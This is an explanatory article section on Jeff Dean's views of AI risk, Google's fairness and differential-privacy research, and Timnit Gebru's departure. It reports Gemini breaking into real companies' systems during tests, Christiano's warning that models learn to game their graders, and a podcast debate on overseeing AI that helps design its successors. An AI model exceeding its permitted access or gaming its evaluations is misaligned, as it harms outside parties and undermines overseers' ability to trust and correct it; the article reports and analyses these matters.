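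In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on preparing for AGI. Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, said that the technology "can and should be regulated", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief AI readiness officer, had signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, and Fortune (2026) reported her view that the odds are "not zero". Someone who thought takeover very unlikely could agree with that, but it still differs from dismissing the risk as "completely made-up".

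The evidence on engineering is less favorable to Google. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Gemini had got into real companies' systems during tests, and Google confirmed it. This was an accident in the sense of the 2016 paper, not an attempt at takeover, and people found out about it, as the engineering view would lead one to expect. But it was a serious accident, because the ordinary precaution of keeping a test separate from the outside world had failed and outsiders bore the consequences.

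Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others, has drawn a much darker conclusion. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He attributed the risk to a form of reward hacking. Training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and he worried that they were learning to game the grading.

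This is the same kind of behavior as the robot that closes its eyes, but in a system capable enough for it to matter. Gaming a grader is still far from seizing power, and others in the field dispute Christiano's forecast of three years. But Christiano helped to set extreme scenarios aside in 2016 and knows the engineering case well.

Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for a slowdown in AI development. Demis Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed it. Their support suggests that they doubted safety work could keep up with the current pace of development. But company leaders may have other motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the legislation that Amodei proposed in November as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that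 serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Laboratories that have fallen behind, as Google's had that summer, may also welcome a slowdown.

Some of the researchers who described practical faults in 2016 now give those faults as their main reason for fearing a takeover. This undercuts the claim that worrying about takeover distracts from practical safety, though it doesn't show that a takeover will happen.

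### What Dean has said since

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Dean described two extreme views of the danger, that AI would overwhelm people and that nobody need worry at all, and placed himself "somewhere in the middle". He wanted to use policy and technical safeguards to steer AI away from a future in which "the computer will take over and have unlimited control". He called this "an engineering problem" and compared it to writing aircraft software, where developers have a good record of making a risky activity safe.

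The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that nobody puts a Boeing 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and gets version 1,000 back a few years later. AI systems that helped design their successors might develop in something like that way. A hidden fault could then pass from one version to the next, and AI might have written much of the software meant to check for it.

Dean answered that a system could explore research ideas while a person decided which changes went into the main code. Google could also limit what users did with a model by offering it only through its own services. Noam Shazeer, the other guest, put more trust in models that check the output of other models, because he thought recognising a problem is easier than generating text. Dean granted that making such systems safe was "not an easy problem by any means", but thought engineers could do it.

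Dean's safeguard depends on the reviewer understanding the proposed changes well enough to refuse a bad one. This gets harder as the systems propose more changes, and he did not explain how a reviewer would keep up.

Dean's tone had changed since 2016, but that does not show that he had changed his mind. He did not mention the Reddit answer or say how likely he thought a takeover was. A person can consider an outcome far-fetched and still want safeguards against it, and if ACS quoted him correctly, Dean was already concerned about safety in 2016.

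Dean's present work brings him closer to the situation Patel described. His new company, Discovery Loop, has raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

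## Diversity, fairness and privacy

In the same reply in which he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, Dean said he was concerned that AI research, and computer science as a whole, had too little diversity. He thought the team needed a wider range of contributors to achieve its mission of improving people's lives. ACS quotes him as saying that people with different expertise and perspectives achieve "things that none of you could do individually", since nobody has every skill and viewpoint the work requires.

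Timnit Gebru, then a doctoral student of Fei-Fei Li's at Stanford, made a similar point a few months later. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how she counted the other Black people she met at the 2016 NIPS conference, six among 8,500 attendees. She then posted on Facebook that a machine takeover did not worry her, but that "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance" among AI researchers did. While Dean had spoken of what a mixed team could achieve, Gebru warned that a technology built without many of the people it affected would harm them.

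### The Brain Residency

Dean gave the Brain Residency as his example of useful diversity. In September 2017 he wrote that it had grown from 27 residents in its first year to 36 in its second.

On Reddit, Dean mostly listed differences in the residents' academic fields, which included physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, electrical engineering and computer science. He also mentioned "other kinds of diversity" but did not specify them. Dean and Phillips (2017), in *Google Brain Residency Program*, similarly describe the residents by their degrees, subjects and years in industry. Neither post includes figures on the residents' gender or ethnicity.

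The residents did well, submitting 21 papers in their first seven months, including one on using a neural network to design other neural networks. But Google had picked them from more than 2,200 applicants and given them experienced mentors and a great deal of computing power. A group of 27 computer scientists chosen with the same care might have done as well, so the Residency is weak evidence even for the benefits of mixing disciplines, and it hardly bears on race or gender.

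### Better research and fairer systems

The 2016 exchange mixed two claims, that a diverse staff does better research and that its systems will treat people fairly. A diverse and productive team can still build an unfair system, because a trained network depends heavily on its data. Simonite describes how Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a young Nigerian-Canadian programmer at the start-up Clarifai, helped build a program to detect photographs containing nudity or violence. The program wrongly flagged people of colour more often, because they appeared more often in the pornography and other material the team used for training.

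In a 2019 interview for American Scientist's *First Person*, Dean discussed diversity and bias separately. When asked about staff, he said that products used by billions of people should come from "the breadth of people that use them", and pointed to Google's new laboratory in Ghana. He answered a question about bias by talking about data, giving the example that a program trained on photographs of North American weddings may do badly on Indian ones. He added that engineers could also adjust a biased model's output.

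A diverse staff can still help, because people often notice faults that affect people like themselves. Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian American student at MIT, noticed that some face-detection programs worked less well on Black people, and her work with Gebru showed that commercial systems for guessing gender were highly inaccurate for Black women. But the person who notices a fault also needs a way to measure it and enough authority to get it fixed.

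### Equality of opportunity

In October 2016, two months after the Reddit session, Google Brain published a paper proposing a way to measure one kind of unfairness. The paper shows what the team was working on at the time, but none of the reported AMA answers mentions it.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a post for Google's research blog, Hardt (2016) noted that every predictor makes mistakes. If a lender has little data on some group, its software will probably make more mistakes about that group, and may label people who would repay as bad risks. Deleting race or gender from the data doesn't solve this, because other details, combined, can reveal them.

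Another rule, called demographic parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants from every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy it by choosing good borrowers from one group and unqualified ones from another. It would also rule out even a perfect predictor if the groups repaid at different rates. They proposed comparing only the people who would repay:

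Pr(approved | would repay, group A) = Pr(approved | would repay, group B)

People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the lender uses the same credit score cut-off for both.

| | Group A | Group B, same cut-off | Group B, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 40 | 40 |
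| Would repay and get a loan | 60 (75%) | 20 (50%) | 30 (75%) |
| Would default and get a loan | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| All loans | 64 | 26 | 45 |

With the same cut-off for both groups, a reliable borrower has a 50% chance of a loan in group B and 75% in group A. Lowering the cut-off for group B makes the chances equal, but the lender makes nine more bad loans. Lending to group B at the same rate as group A (demographic parity) would require 64 loans in group B, where only 40 people would repay, so at least 24 of the loans would go to people who default.

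The lender bears the cost of the nine bad loans. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the lender can reduce the cost by collecting better data, whereas a refused applicant cannot change the lender's software.

They tried the rule on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equality of opportunity kept 92.8% of the profit, and demographic parity kept 69.8%.

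Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that such a test can miss some kinds of unfairness. One lender might mark applicants down for the language they speak at home, which predicts repayment only through its link to their ethnic group. Another might look only at wealth, which predicts repayment directly but also differs between groups. The researchers constructed a case in which the two lenders' scores, outcomes and group memberships had exactly the same statistics. Many people would call only the first lender unfair, but no test based on those statistics could distinguish the two. The rule also takes each group's repayment rate as given, even if past discrimination has left some groups with less money to repay loans.

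Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt explained cut-offs for a general audience in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. Simonite reports that managers held up Google's first fairness paper, apparently this one, for months while they debated whether the company should discuss discrimination by software in public. If it was this paper, it was probably waiting for approval when Dean praised diversity on Reddit.

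### Deep learning with differential privacy

In the 2016 session, a team member whom Tom's Hardware does not name said he would next work on combining deep learning with differential privacy. Colleagues had first released a method for this in July, the month before the AMA, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016).

Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can reveal about whether any one record was in its training data. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for any two training sets *d* and *d*′ that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and for every set *S* of possible results, Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*d*′) ∈ *S*] + δ. The number ε controls how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this, Abadi and colleagues changed each step of training.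 The program calculates how each example would alter the network's weights, scales down any change above a fixed limit, averages the changes and adds random noise. It also keeps a running total of the privacy lost, so that training can stop before the total passes an agreed level.

The noise makes the network less accurate. On handwritten digits, ordinary training reached 98.3%. The private version reached 97% with ε at 8, 95% at 2 and 90% at 0.5. The most accurate of these gives the weakest protection. With ε at 8, the formula allows a result to be nearly 3,000 (*e*<sup>8</sup>) times more likely with a person's record than without it, compared with about 1.6 times at 0.5. On small colour photographs, a harder task, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% even with ε at 8.

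Tom's Hardware suggested that differential privacy might make it easier for Google to get access to patients' data, after criticism of how much it had obtained in the UK. But Abadi and colleagues assume that the company holds all the data in one place, and their method protects only against leaks through the trained network. Dean told American Scientist that people should control whether companies collect their data and should be able to delete it, but differential privacy doesn't let them do either. It may also reduce fairness, because limiting the influence of each example makes it harder for a network to learn from rare ones, and a small group supplies few examples.

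### Gebru's departure from Google

Dean met Gebru in December 2017 at the first Black in AI workshop, which had grown out of her mailing list for Black researchers. He and Samy Bengio, another senior Brain researcher, suggested she join Google. In 2018 she began co-leading Google Brain's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team hired social scientists as well as engineers and was more diverse than most of the company. It noticed, for example, that Gmail's suggested replies used "he" by default for an engineer, and Google changed the feature.

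In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and others wrote a paper on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. Healthcare IT News' *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure* lists the paper's main concerns as environmental impact, financial cost, biased training data, neglect of other research and the illusion that the software understands meaning. The paper reported no new experiments. When Gebru told Dean about it in October, he replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

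In November, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru left the company on 2 December.

Dean gave his account in an email to staff, which Platformer printed in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks for publication review, but the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline. A colleague approved it, and the authors submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. A group from several departments then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". For example, Dean wrote, it discussed the energy used by large models but ignored work on making them more efficient, and it overlooked recent research on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met conditions that included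 naming everyone consulted in the review, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper cited 128 works and that she and her co-authors had sought comments from people who might disagree with them. Managers would not tell her who had objected, and they had her own manager read her the objections from a confidential document. She wrote a six-page response and asked what she should change, but Kacholia only asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it. Gebru then offered to remove her own name if Google explained the review and made future ones more open. Otherwise, she would leave after a period to settle her team. Google refused and ended her employment at once, which she calls a firing. It cited a separate email in which she had told women colleagues that their work on diversity documents was pointless.

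Gebru's colleagues disputed Dean's description of the rules. In a letter reported by Vice, they said most internal approvals came just before a deadline and that 41% came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist quoted by Information Age, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, "never for the quality of the literature review".

Google had also recently added a "sensitive topics" review, which sent researchers to legal, policy and public relations staff before they began certain projects, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A copy of the report in Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), lists bias in Google's own services among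 the sensitive topics. A manager who asked for a positive tone added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges".

### What Google changed

In February 2021 Google finished an internal inquiry but would not disclose the findings. Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity". According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), Google promised to tie part of the pay of staff at vice-president level and above to diversity goals, simplify publication review and adopt new procedures for sensitive departures. KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits* adds that Google would more than double its employee retention staff. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a questionnaire, due by mid-2021, to assess the risk of each project.

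According to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), Gebru replied that Google was now doing some of the things she had "presumably got fired asking for", and that nobody had been held accountable. It was unclear whether the changes gave researchers more freedom. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

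On the day of Dean's apology, Google fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google fired her because she had raised concerns about race and gender. Bengio left for Apple. Alex Hanna, another member of the team, resigned in February 2022 to join Gebru's new research institute. In *On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint*, Hanna (2022) called the team one of the most inclusive she had known, "in spite of the culture of Google, rather than because of" it.

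### What remains disputed

Google still says Gebru resigned. She had said she would leave if the company rejected her terms, but she had not set a date, and Google decided she would go immediately.

Google's reason for wanting the paper withdrawn is harder to establish. Dean was right that the authors gave little notice, but according to the colleagues' figures, so did many others. Missing citations would normally lead to a revision, and Gebru had asked what to revise. Reviewers at a conference on fairness and technology later accepted the paper. The faults Dean named don't explain the order very well. Critics suspect that Google wanted to protect a profitable technology. Its "sensitive topics" review makes that plausible, but no published document confirms this motive.

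Simonite found other possible explanations. Some employees thought rival teams working on responsible AI resented Gebru's group. One researcher called her conduct "very far outside the norm", and Google said managers had withheld their comments partly because they feared she would circulate them. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper.
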